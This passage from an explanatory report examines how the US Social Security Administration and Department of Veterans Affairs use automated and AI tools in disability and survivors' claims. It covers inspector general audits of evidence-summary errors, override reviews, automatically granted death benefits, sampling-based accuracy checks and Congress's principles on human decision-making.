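SSA adopted these tools while disability claims were taking longer to process. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the average processing time at state agencies rose from 121 to 219 days and the number of cases each worker completed fell by 21%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease and 81 Percent Increase* (2025). The auditors noted that the drop in productivity coincided with the loss of experienced staff, including disability examiners.

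By SSA's own figures, the backlog has since shrunk and decisions have become faster. Pending claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 in March 2026, the Washington Examiner reports, and the agency processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, 10% more than the year before. In July 2026 SSA's head of disability adjudication wrote that initial decisions were arriving 40 days faster than in January 2025 and that examiners were clearing 13% more cases a week (Ortis (2026), in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*).

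These gains don't show how much the AI tools contributed. SSA also reorganised its disability operations, and by July 2026 examiners had decided more than 150,000 claims under the temporary authority. An Urban Institute analysis also found that people filed 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. A drop of that size over a full year would be about 150,000 claims, or roughly a third of the fall in the backlog.

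Savin, Freitag and Borus report in *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* that the same analysis found SSA was denying more claims at the initial stage. A denial reduces the initial backlog just as an award does. If more of the denials are wrong, some of the work has only moved to the appeals stage, and wrongly denied claimants who don't appeal miss out on benefits they were due.

Meanwhile the agency cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce and its largest reduction ever, and closed six of its ten regional offices. *Social Security unraveling* (2026), an article by the same three researchers, adds that in June 2025 SSA took disability processing times and other performance measures off its website. The examiners who decide initial claims work for the states, so the federal job cuts mainly affected the people who take applications, answer questions and sort out problems.

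Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 lawyers and other benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. The specialists described longer waits, lost paperwork, calls routed to offices that couldn't help, and AI phone systems that didn't answer their questions. One lawyer had a homeless and seriously ill client whose case had stalled because staff couldn't find documents she had submitted three years earlier. Several said that regional office closures had removed the people they used to contact when a local office made an obvious mistake.

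Interviews with advocates can't establish how common these problems are. The researchers published with two disability rights organisations, and people who represent claimants see the cases that go wrong. But the advocates' clients had expert help, and people applying alone probably fared worse. None of the complaints concerns QDD, IMAGEN or Insight directly. They matter for those tools because an error is easier to correct when the claimant can reach someone with the authority to correct it. Among other changes, the researchers recommend a way to fix clearly mistaken state decisions before the claimant has to appeal.

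### Who has the final say

According to Albach, SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told claimants' representatives in spring 2026 that AI would inevitably play a role at the agency but would never make the final decision on disability. That promise rules out fully automated disability decisions, but SSA could still use software to choose which claims come first, which pages an examiner reads and how to word the reasons for a decision.

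The National Academy of Social Insurance task force asks for more than that. It proposes four principles for SSA's use of AI in disability claims:

1. Do not use AI to limit or impede the rights of applicants and beneficiaries.
2. Prioritise human decision-making.
3. Prevent, reduce and mitigate bias.
4. Improve fairness.

Under the first principle, SSA would not use AI as the final authority for denying benefits. Under the second, it could automate routine administration but not benefit decisions. In the third and fourth, the task force wants SSA to use AI to reduce the bias already in the system and to make sure that faster decisions for some groups also help the rest. SSA would currently struggle to show progress on bias because it has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades.

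The task force adds practical safeguards, including outside oversight, independent evaluation of each tool, stricter purchasing rules and protection of medical data. Its members heard opposing views of this caution. Some critics argue that AI applied to poor people almost never improves their access to benefits. Others warn that heavy safeguards would leave the present system in place, with its own risks. Applicants, who can wait seven months for a first decision, have some reason to share both concerns.

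The task force is more sceptical of human oversight than its second principle suggests. It cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a person doesn't become an effective overseer "simply by virtue of being human". Examiners may check a new tool carefully during its trial, then gradually stop once it has usually been right, especially if they have a large backlog. The task force therefore wants SSA to keep monitoring whether examiners exercise independent judgement.

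SSA's internal framework required an impact assessment, a risk assessment and a technical description for each AI system, plus a report on bias for systems that affect people's rights. The agency created the framework under Biden-era federal guidance that the Trump administration has since withdrawn, and the task force could not tell which parts would remain. The required documents mostly describe the software, so SSA would also have to study the examiners to find out whether they still disagree with the software when they should.

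## Evidence summaries for veterans' disability claims

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the claims processors who decide disability claims often start from a summary written by software called Automated Decision Support (ADS). ADS searches the veteran's file and federal records and extracts what it identifies as the key evidence. It does much the same work as Social Security's IMAGEN, but there is more evidence about its accuracy because VA's inspector general has compared early ADS summaries with the underlying medical records.

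### How Automated Decision Support works

Traditionally, one VA employee gathers the evidence on a claim and passes it to a second, known as a rater, who decides the claim and sets the rating. ADS takes over much of the gathering for the conditions it covers. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at Arizona State University, describes four steps:

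1. The software collects the veteran's medical records from VA and from military service.
2. It scans them for keywords and data points.
3. It writes a summary for the rater.
4. It determines whether the file contains enough evidence for a decision, and orders a medical examination if it doesn't.

Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that the automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The fourth step does involve a decision, though not the final one. VA has a legal duty to help veterans obtain evidence, but if the software wrongly treats a file as complete, the claim reaches the rater without an examination that might have supported it. The rater can still order the examination, but has to notice that it is missing.

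Besides retrieving documents, ADS can check whether a veteran meets a requirement. In GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, Devlin gives the example of a Navy veteran whose claim depends on having served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. The software checks the service record and shows the rater a screen indicating that the veteran has met the requirement. A rater who accepts that result without opening the record has in effect let the software make the finding.

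VA started ADS at a single office in Boise, Idaho, in December 2021. By May 2026 the tool covered more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. It was handling about 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, and VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027. The tool could save a lot of time. In July 2026 about 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were still at the evidence-gathering stage, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

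### One blood-pressure claim

VA began with claims from veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and said it had worsened. It chose this condition because the rating criteria are objective. Blood pressure fluctuates, so the rater looks for the "predominant" reading, meaning the most common one.

*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by VA's inspector general, describes one such claim. (VBA is the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that handles claims.) The software searched the veteran's treatment records and put two blood-pressure readings on the summary sheet, only one of which was high enough to justify a higher rating. It missed a third reading from the same day, which was too low for an increase. The rater granted the increase, apparently using only the two readings on the sheet.

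Two of the three readings pointed against a higher rating, but the sheet left out one of those two, so it showed one reading on each side. Both readings on the sheet were genuine, so its precision was 1.0, but its recall was 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

A note on the sheet warned raters that the software did not check every source and that they had to check the rest by hand. The rater could have found the third reading by opening the treatment records. The veteran had no reason to appeal a higher payment, so the mistake was found only because auditors happened to select the claim.

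Other errors were easier to spot. One sheet listed a blood-pressure reading from 1902, more than half a century before the veteran's birth, and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressures. Some sheets included readings from emergency room visits without mentioning the circumstances, which a rater needs to know because a reading taken in distress may not reflect the veteran's usual condition.

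### The inspector general's 2023 review

The auditors drew two random samples from the 183 blood-pressure claims that VA completed with the tool between December 2021 and September 2022. They added the later sample after VA said it had improved the search software.

| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completed with the tool | 97 | 86 |
| Claims sampled | 30 | 30 |
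| Deficient summary sheets | 11 | 17 |
| Inaccurate decisions | 8 | 8 |

Altogether, 28 of the 60 summary sheets were deficient and 16 of the 60 decisions were inaccurate. VA OIG says in its official summary of the review that the inaccuracies were "largely caused by confusing guidance", although The War Horse reported that the software's failures led to them. The table is consistent with VA OIG's explanation, since deficient sheets became more common between the two samples while the number of inaccurate decisions stayed the same, but the samples are too small to prove it.

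The confusion was over how many readings a rater needed. In December 2021 a leader of the automation project emailed the Boise office that one reading was enough if it fitted the other evidence and was not taken during a time of distress. VA's claims manual required three readings when a doctor examined a veteran for an increased rating. Raters told the auditors that they would decide the same claim differently depending on whether it was part of the project.

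One veteran's records for the relevant year contained only one reading. The rater denied the increase on that basis without ordering an examination, and VA OIG considered the denial premature. A perfect summary sheet would not have prevented this mistake, because there were no other readings to find.

VA's experts disagreed about relying on a single blood pressure reading. Its lawyers advised that the law did not prohibit it, while a medical opinion from its health service said that one reading could not establish the predominant pressure. In January 2023 VA decided to require three readings. Its quality staff then re-examined 35 automated claims decided on a single reading and found that 27 (77%) needed correction. The staff had picked out the claims most likely to be wrong, so that figure is not the error rate for the tool as a whole.

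The software still contributed to some of the errors, as the case of the missing third reading shows. VA told the auditors that there was "no direct link" between its decision support technology and the accuracy of decisions, because raters must review all the evidence anyway. But the raters told the auditors there was a risk that they would use only the summary sheet.

VA's internal checks had missed the problem. Its reviewers examined 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate. A contractor later found errors on all 37 sheets it examined. Project leaders could not explain the difference, but suggested that the internal reviewers, who were claims specialists, lacked expertise in automation. VA's ordinary quality programmes had checked the decisions in only three of the 183 claims, and found no errors.

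### What VA has changed since

VA agreed to program the software with the three-reading rule, which requires an examination if the veteran's file has fewer than three readings. VA also adopted a staged plan for testing the tool on each condition and set up a process for its policy and automation offices to agree on guidance. The inspector general signed off on VA's progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse. The sign-off means VA had done enough to satisfy the recommendations, but it doesn't include a new error rate.

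The 2023 results are a poor guide to how accurate ADS is today. They cover one condition in the project's first ten months, and Devlin says VA now updates the software every six to eight weeks. An error rate measured in 2026 would also need to be remeasured regularly to stay useful.

Staff still report omissions. Jason Anderson, a rater until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed or correct its mistakes. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, heard similar complaints from employees at three VA offices in 2025. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an examination, and the judge sent it back.

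These accounts show that the tool still makes mistakes, but not how often. VA's press secretary told the Howard Center that there was no evidence that ADS was causing errors. VA could test that claim by repeating the 2023 review on a current sample covering several conditions.

### How VA samples accuracy

Devlin told Congress that VA's accuracy over the previous 12 months was 93.95%, the highest in two years. That rate is issue-based, meaning that reviewers score each medical condition in a claim separately. VA reported 83.31% on the stricter claim-based measure, under which every part of a claim must be right.

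The two figures are compatible. If raters decide each condition correctly 93.95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will get every condition right in about 83% of three-condition claims (0.9395³ = 0.829). Sandra Flint, another VA official, told Congress that the department had switched to the issue-based measure because it shows where mistakes occur. A veteran who wants to know the chance that VA got the whole claim right needs the claim-based measure.

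The issue-based rate is below VA's target, which the Howard Center reports as 96% and The War Horse as 98%.

VA runs two sampling programmes. One measures accuracy nationally, and in the other, local specialists check three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. Random selection is a strength that the patent office's supervisory reviews lack. When the inspector general examined VA's programmes in 2023, neither was designed to give reliable results for a single condition, let alone for claims that used ADS. The overall accuracy rate could therefore rise while the tool made decisions worse for some conditions.

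A high overall accuracy rate can hide frequent errors in one type of claim. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports on another inspector general's review, unrelated to ADS, which estimated that 17,900 of 47,300 decisions on painful scars, or about 38%, contained at least one error. VA reported overall accuracy above 90% during that period. It replied that only seven of the 60 errors auditors actually found had led to improper payments.

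Separating errors that change a payment from those that don't is fair. But VA then divided the seven payment errors by all 47,300 decisions, most of which nobody had checked, to get 0.015%. This calculation counts every unchecked decision as correct, as the patent office's error rate for examiners does. The auditors projected from their sample that there were 920 overpayments, or about 2% of the decisions.

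The results on appeal are less favourable. The Howard Center found that VA recorded over 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before ADS began, and over 329,000 in 2026. VA attributes the increase to a fourfold rise since 2020 in the number of refusals that went to higher-level review, a form of appeal within the department. That could explain most of the fivefold rise in errors, but not why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from 23% to 35%.

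ADS is one possible cause of that increase. Others include the PACT Act of 2022, which set complicated new rules on toxic exposure, and the thousands of inexperienced staff VA hired to apply it. VA's statistics do not separate human errors from automated ones, so they cannot show whether the software contributed. They also leave out mistakes in claims that veterans did not appeal.

### Whether the tool made decisions faster

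The average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days in spring 2026, a drop of 42%. Devlin credited automation among other things. Several other changes would have shortened the wait even without ADS:

- VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and many of them had gained experience by 2025.
- It raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month for much of 2025.
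- It improved the system that moves claims from busy offices to those with spare capacity.
- It gained wider access to digital records.

VA itself has given different explanations. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, VA's press secretary attributes a 61% fall in the backlog over the previous year to workload management and overtime, without mentioning AI.

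In the early blood-pressure project, VA calculated that a claim took 61.3 days by the traditional route and 25.1 days with automation, but staff had given the automated claims priority. A VA official told the inspector general's team that priority alone might explain the improvement, and that the advantage would disappear once every claim had priority.

A randomized trial could separate these effects. VA would take claims eligible for ADS, assign half at random to raters without the summary, and give both halves the same priority. Reviewers would then compare the time taken and the accuracy of the decisions. The trial will get harder to arrange as VA approaches its goal of using ADS on 90% of claims, because few offices will still have staff who routinely gather evidence without it.

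### Who checks the summaries

At a congressional hearing on 13 July 2026, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said that a trained VA employee decides every disability claim. VA has indefinitely paused a planned tool that would have proposed a rating for the rater to approve. It does, however, grant some survivors' death benefits with no human involved.

The hearing raised doubts about whether those staff have time to check the software's output. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said automation often produced incorrect information, and that examiners had come to feel more like an "unpaid software tester" than a claims examiner. She added that VA punished them for missing production targets but did not give them reliable tools.

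The staff union, AFGE, says in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that automated screening of private medical records can take 15 to 30 days before a claims processor sees them. It says the results sometimes list conditions the veteran never claimed or mark a claim as ready for a rating when it isn't. The union also complains that managers don't consistently reduce quotas when computer systems fail, and that new raters train on PDF files for weeks before they can use the real claims system. The union has an interest in protecting jobs and gives no error counts, but its complaints are specific enough that VA could check them against its own logs.

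Thomas, the Government Accountability Office's chief scientist, was optimistic about some of VA's AI, such as a model that detects fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details. He warned that deploying AI quickly without attention to governance had already caused unintended consequences, and that VA needed reliable data and human oversight first. VA had not yet completed 15 of the 43 recommendations his office had made on the disability programme since 2021. He also described a severe shortage of AI expertise across the federal government, which makes it harder for agencies to evaluate the tools they buy.

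Even without AI, an official can sign a decision after little or no review. VA OIG (2025) investigated an allegation that an employee had approved rating decisions without the required reviews. Hennings (2026) reports in *Thousands of VA Disability Decisions Rubber-Stamped Without Review* that one senior employee in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims over three years, 19 times the national average. At 250 working days a year, that is about 114 claims a day, or roughly four minutes each. VA could detect similar behaviour among raters who use ADS by flagging those who decide large files implausibly fast.

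If raters check every summary against the full file, as VA requires, the tool saves them little reading time, so most of the saving would have to come from collecting records faster. The inspector general concluded in 2023 that the summary sheets had not reduced the burden of reading. Raters who skip the check save much more time but may miss the third blood-pressure reading.

### Overriding the rating software

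Claims processors can also make mistakes by rejecting correct output from software. After gathering the evidence, they use a separate program, the Veterans Benefits Management System for Rating, to work out the rating and payment. It applies written rules, calculates results and displays warnings. Staff can override these, and sometimes need to, because the program's output doesn't always match the evidence or current policy.

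VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024. Auditors examined a sample of 244 overrides of five types:

| What the processor overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Unwarranted or badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 137 | 75% |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice ("pyramiding") | 25,900 | 61 | 36% |
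| Warning about extra payments for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None |
| Calculated rating | 12,600 | 24 | None |
| Calculated start date for payments | 160 | 12 | None |

About 5,200 overrides were unwarranted. In another 4,700, the processor was right to override the system but gave no valid reason. One processor rated a veteran's flat feet and plantar fasciitis separately, using the same foot pain to support both ratings, and dismissed the program's warning. VA overpaid that veteran by about $3,700. In another case, a processor ordered a needless re-examination and kept a temporary 100% rating when the rules required a reduction to 10%, which cost VA about $16,000 in excess benefits.

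Auditors found that twelve of the sampled overrides led to a total of about $67,200 in avoidable payments and examinations, a small amount in a programme that paid out $152.5 billion that year. Most of the unwarranted overrides had not yet affected a payment but could do so if the veteran's combined rating changed.

The absence of errors in the last three rows offers limited reassurance, because VA's own review in fiscal year 2025, which focused on overrides of calculated ratings, judged only about 64% of them accurate. At that rate, the auditors would almost certainly have found at least one error among the 24 in their sample. The two reviews presumably covered different cases or used different standards.

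Removing processors' power to override the program would make things worse, because some of its results are wrong. In the auditors' sample, all 12 processors who changed the calculated start date for payments were right to do so. VA needs to distinguish those corrections from mistakes, which is much easier when processors record their reasons.

The program already requires a reason for every override, but VA had never published guidance on what the reason should contain. If a processor overrides a pyramiding warning and writes only "evidence reviewed", a quality reviewer has to work through the file again. If the processor instead writes that one rating is based on heel pain and the other on a deformity of the arch, the reviewer can check both facts in the medical examination. Writing that explanation might also make the processor notice when both ratings are based on the same pain.

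Processors' reasons for overriding the software also help the people who maintain it. If hundreds of processors override the same warning and give the same sound explanation, the rule behind the warning is probably wrong or out of date. If their explanations are muddled, the processors probably need training. Recorded reasons also help veterans who appeal, because the appeal reviewer can see why VA departed from the calculated result.

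Requiring reasons only for overrides encourages processors to accept the program's results, even when they are wrong. A processor under a production quota can accept a result with a click but has to stop and write to disagree. VA could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short explanation in a random sample of accepted results.

Someone also has to read the explanations. VA assigned quality teams to review overrides in January 2018, then dropped the procedure in February 2019 after finding that it was inefficient and that most overrides were correct. All four offices the auditors visited had unreviewed overrides dating from 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000. Some staff did not know that the review tools existed. VA has agreed to publish guidance, restart the reviews and give processors individual feedback. It aims to finish a new tracking dashboard by 31 December 2026, according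 to FedScoop's *VA OIG*.

The same kind of record would help VA evaluate ADS. Raters who found a blood-pressure reading or a doctor's note missing from the summary could log it with a link to the page. The log would include only the omissions raters noticed, so VA would still need auditors to search a random sample of files from scratch.

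## Veterans' death benefits granted with no human involved

When a veteran dies of a condition caused by military service, VA pays the surviving spouse, children or parents a monthly tax-free benefit called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation (DIC). Software handles thousands of DIC claims a year end to end, making the award, authorising the payment and producing the letter without any VA employee looking at the case. On disability claims, a rater still makes the decision after reading the summary from Automated Decision Support.

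### From death certificate to payment

A survivor can qualify for DIC in any of four cases: the veteran died of a service-connected disability, died of a condition that the law presumes service caused, had a 100% disability rating at death, or died because of VA medical treatment.

Some of these grounds are easier to automate than others. VA assigned the 100% rating itself, so it can confirm it from its records. Deciding whether a service-connected disability caused a death can take medical judgement, because a doctor may have described the cause on the death certificate in different terms from VA's records.

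VA began with the easier kind. It has made end-to-end grants based on a 100% rating since 2014, and those survivors need not even file a formal claim. It later extended automation to deaths from service-connected conditions, and has given both November 2019 and May 2020 as the start. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes the process for these claims:

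1. The software scans the application, death certificate and other documents and extracts data from them.
2. It applies fixed rules to the data.
3. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software prepares a decision and authorises the payment.
4. It generates a letter telling the survivor the result.

If a claim fails a rule at any stage, the software sends it to staff in Philadelphia, where one employee gathers the evidence and another decides the claim. VA doesn't let the employee who implements a decision authorise it, so these claims normally pass through at least three people.

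The software can grant a DIC claim but can't refuse one. If it misses an eligible claimant, a person still considers the claim, but the claimant waits longer, as with Social Security's fast track. A grant can also pay too little if the software sets the wrong start date or leaves out the extra payment for a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver. The survivor then receives an award letter and may never learn that VA owed more.

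Survivors have gained from faster processing. GovCIO Media reports that pending DIC claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. VA attributed the fall to the resources it put into these claims. The figures don't separate out the effect of automation.

### Rules written once and applied thousands of times

Staff at the Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of VA that runs survivors' programmes, write the rules for deciding claims, and VA's technology office turns them into code. The software doesn't learn how to decide from past cases. It may misread a poor scan, but the rules always give the same result for the same data. People exercise judgement when they write the rules, perhaps years before a claim arrives.

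A defective rule therefore causes the same mistake in every claim it is applied to. It is also easier to trace than a flaw in a learned model, because staff can find the rule, correct it and list the claims it affected. VA's automation of burial benefits illustrates both points.

That software pays burial and plot allowances. It can't read an itemised funeral bill, so it is supposed to send staff any claims for the cost of transporting the body. A law that Congress had passed two years earlier took effect on 5 January 2023 and let many more survivors claim this cost. But VA and its lawyers had overlooked part of the change, and nobody had written a rule to send the newly eligible claims to staff. The software wrongly denied about 4,000 of them, according to VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025).

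In one case, a surviving spouse applied in June 2023 and enclosed an itemised receipt. The software correctly paid the burial and plot allowances 17 days later but refused the transport claim. Staff in Philadelphia corrected the mistake in September and paid the spouse $655.

VA's lawyers had pointed out the gap in March 2023, and a new rule went live in August. VA then identified about 5,600 claims that the software might have wrongly denied, and staff finished re-examining them in February 2024. VA would have had far more trouble finding 5,600 scattered mistakes made by raters.

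Auditors estimated that the clean-up missed another 1,300 claims in which survivors never received their transport costs, a shortfall of about $743,000. Their sample covered only eligible claimants with a funeral bill on file, and VA wrongly processed about 79% of that group's transport claims. The software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly.

Fixed rules also apply a single reading of a disputed policy to every claim. In about 900 claims, the survivor ticked "no" when asked whether they were responsible for transport costs but enclosed a bill showing that they had incurred them. One section of VA's manual supported paying these claims and another supported refusing them. Managers and staff in Philadelphia gave the auditors conflicting answers about what they would do. The software went by the ticked box every time, so none of these survivors received the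 money, though some probably would have if those employees had decided the claims.

The burial software was never supposed to decide transport claims, but it denied them because a rule was missing. A system allowed to grant claims but not deny them protects claimants only if its rules identify every claim it can't handle. By November 2024, VA had 98 reasons for moving a burial claim from automation to an employee.

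### What auditors found in 8,100 grants

For the DIC review, VA OIG examined grants that the software made from September 2023 through August 2024 for deaths from service-connected conditions. It left out grants based on a 100% rating or on a death caused by VA treatment. After excluding other claims outside its scope, it estimated that 8,119 grants remained.

Auditors drew two random samples of 80 claims. One covered claims where high blood pressure (hypertension) was a primary or contributing cause of death, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes in those claims. The other covered claims with all other causes of death.

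The evidence supported most of the grants. Nearly all the decisions or letters, however, had legal or procedural defects:

| Defect | Sampled cases, out of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the full explanation that VA's manual then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter did not list the evidence as required | 145 | At least 7,000 |
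| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed disabilities in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Survivor received a wrong payment | 9 | At least 189 |

These defects differ greatly in seriousness. A survivor loses no money when a summary is in the wrong order, but a wrong payment can continue every month. WHQR's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), uses "ruined" for all the affected claims, which is the wrong word when an eligible survivor received the correct amount and a poor letter.

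The review can't show whether the software does worse than people, because the auditors didn't sample similar claims decided by staff. Staff decisions probably have some of the same defects. VA officials told the auditors that claims processors often wrote a short explanation when the manual called for a long one.

In late 2025 the auditors looked at 20 more automated decisions, made that September and October, and found similar errors.

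### How many payments were wrong

Nine wrong payments in 160 cases is 5.6%. But hypertension claims made up half the sample and only about 12% of the grants, so the auditors had to weight the results. VA OIG doesn't publish the weights or say how the nine errors divided between the two samples. Its totals do allow both to be worked out. Each sampled hypertension case stands for about 12.4 grants and each of the others for about 89.1. Only one split of the nine errors then produces the published estimate:

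(5 × 12.4) + (4 × 89.1) ≈ 418 grants

That is about 5% of the 8,119. An estimate based on nine cases is imprecise, so VA OIG uses lower bounds in the body of its report, which are 189 grants, or about 2%, and $2.7 million. Its statistical appendix gives a best estimate of $6.7 million, or about $16,000 per affected grant.

The lower bound is a cautious choice for auditors who want a finding that VA can't dispute, but it's a poor guide to how often the software makes mistakes. The best estimate is more than twice as high, and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is 713 grants, or almost 9%.

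VA complained that the auditors hadn't explained how they determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had made no such determination. It had no good reason to make one, since it found five errors in one sample of 80 and four in the other.

The auditors found four kinds of payment error. The software granted benefits for a condition unrelated to service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out the caregiver payment. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but VA OIG's figure also includes underpayments. Nieberg also notes that the investigators found no wrongful denials, but they sampled only grants and so were very unlikely to find any.

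In one of Nieberg's examples, a veteran died of heart disease in 2023. Two days after reviewing the family's claim, the software approved payments totalling $22,692. It had apparently treated hypertension and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as the same condition. VA would have needed a medical opinion to link them. If the cause was a rule that matched the word "hypertension" in two records, the software would repeat the mistake whenever the two conditions appeared together, and VA could find the other cases with a simple search for "pulmonary".

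### What the letters left out

Federal law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered and identify any findings in the claimant's favour, whether it grants or refuses the claim. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. They often omitted, for example, evidence that the claimant was the veteran's surviving spouse. Most letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred survivors to a generic attachment on the legal criteria.

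The findings can matter even after a survivor wins, because a favourable finding binds VA in any future decision unless it contains a clear and unmistakable error. If VA later questioned whether a widow's marriage was valid, she could rely on a recorded finding that she was an eligible spouse. Without one, she might have to prove the marriage again.

An incomplete letter can also make it harder for a survivor to notice a wrong payment. The letters didn't give the date VA received each document, which can affect when payments should begin. A survivor would have to find those dates elsewhere to check the start date.

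VA maintains that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, arguing that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. That argument addresses complaints about too few findings or findings in the wrong document, but not how a notice with no findings would comply. VA's survivors' benefits staff had agreed with the auditors on this point in May 2025.

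VA had known about the missing evidence for years. In April 2020 one of its analysts reported in the system for tracking software defects that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service didn't accept that this was a defect, reasoning that the decision would list the certificate and the letter would list the application, so it took no action. VA closed the report that month, and the defect persisted even though it was easy to trace.

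VA dealt with the missing explanations by removing the requirement for a long explanation from its manual for all survivors' claims. It did this in March 2025, the month the auditors first presented their findings. VA OIG agrees that a short explanation is often enough. But claims processors must still add detail when a decision needs it, such as how they weighed conflicting evidence, and the software can't recognise those cases.

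### Why the quality checks missed the defects

VA has separate quality checklists for claims decided by staff and claims decided by software. For a staff decision, reviewers check whether the employee gathered the right evidence, summarised it fully and reached an appropriate result. For an automated decision, they check whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to grant the claim.

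A reviewer using the automation checklist could pass a correct award with a legally deficient letter, because the checklist didn't cover all the legally required contents of the letter, the explanation in the decision or the details of the evidence. Nearly all the defects VA OIG found were in those parts.

VA also reviews this software after each upgrade and in response to apparent trends. Neither kind of review led to any recommendation for improving the automation during the year the auditors examined.

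VA agreed to revise the automation checklist but said it would never mirror the one for staff. It reasoned that the staff checklist exists to catch "human variance", the differences in how employees handle similar claims, and that automated rules don't produce such differences.

If every letter comes from the same template, there is a reasonable argument for checking fewer automated claims, because a lawyer who reads one letter carefully can find a defect that affects all of them. That doesn't justify leaving the letter out of the review. A mistake that one employee makes occasionally might affect a few dozen survivors, while the same mistake in a template affects everyone who receives the letter.

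Because the software is consistent, reviewers can find many of its defects with a small sample. If a defect affects 5% of claims, a random sample of 45 has about a 90% chance of including at least one example, whether the software has decided 8,000 claims or 80,000. For example, in VA's monthly check of burial claims for March 2023, reviewers looked at 45 claims, found errors in nine, and reported for the first time that the software wasn't applying the new transport rules. To have the same chance of catching a rarer defect that affects one claim in 200, reviewers would need a sample of about 460.

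Scott Hope, national service director of Disabled American Veterans, told Nieberg that he supports rules-based processing but expects some people to become complacent and rely on it too much. He also thinks VA will have to expand its checking as the software handles more claims. The range of checks matters more than their number for finding defects in the rules, but VA would need more reviewers to catch misread documents and unusual medical histories, because these differ from claim to claim.

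In August 2022 VA staff found that burial letters didn't mention the decision on transport costs. They requested a change to the software, but VA weighs such requests against those from other benefit programmes in a quarterly planning round. It still hadn't made the change in December 2024, and auditors estimated that about 4,700 claims in their review period had the defect.

### What Congress asked for

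VA automates these grants despite two principles that Congress wrote into law. Section 701(b) of the PACT Act, printed in U.S. Congress' *117th Congress Public Law 168*, required VA to submit a plan for modernising its benefits computer systems and to describe how it intended to incorporate nine principles. One is that automation of claims analysis or decisions "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation". Another is that VA employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits.

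Those two principles don't fit well with software that may grant claims but not deny them. VA leaves denials to people, but Congress specifically named approvals and grants, which VA lets the software decide alone.

VA's lawyers advised in August 2022, a week before the act became law, that the principles are aspirational. They pointed to the word "should" and concluded that VA only had to describe how it would incorporate the principles. In their view, the section wouldn't stop VA from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically.

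The history of the wording supports them. An earlier bill, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, passed the House in May 2022 with almost the same list under the heading "sense of Congress", which Congress uses for opinions rather than commands. The PACT Act dropped that heading but made the principles part of the plan's contents, so they still don't directly prohibit anything.

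Even on the lawyers' reading, VA had to give Congress a description, and VA OIG found that description incomplete. Neither the plan of March 2023 nor its supplement of December 2024 disclosed that software was granting some DIC claims with no human involved. VA can't have thought this irrelevant, because before the act passed it had asked its lawyers how the section would affect DIC automation. The omission left Congress unable to decide whether to accept an exception to its own principle, though it doesn't prove that VA meant to conceal the practice.

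There is a good case for an exception. Thomas notes that section 701(b) also called for VA to embrace automated decision support, so Congress wasn't opposed to all automation. If VA itself gave a veteran a 100% rating, making the surviving spouse wait for an employee to confirm it adds little protection. The case is weaker when the claim depends on the cause of death, as the confusion over pulmonary hypertension shows.

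DIC is separate from disability compensation, so officials' assurances to Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim don't cover these survivors. The software may still be resolving the kind of medical question that a rater decides on a disability claim.

### What VA has corrected

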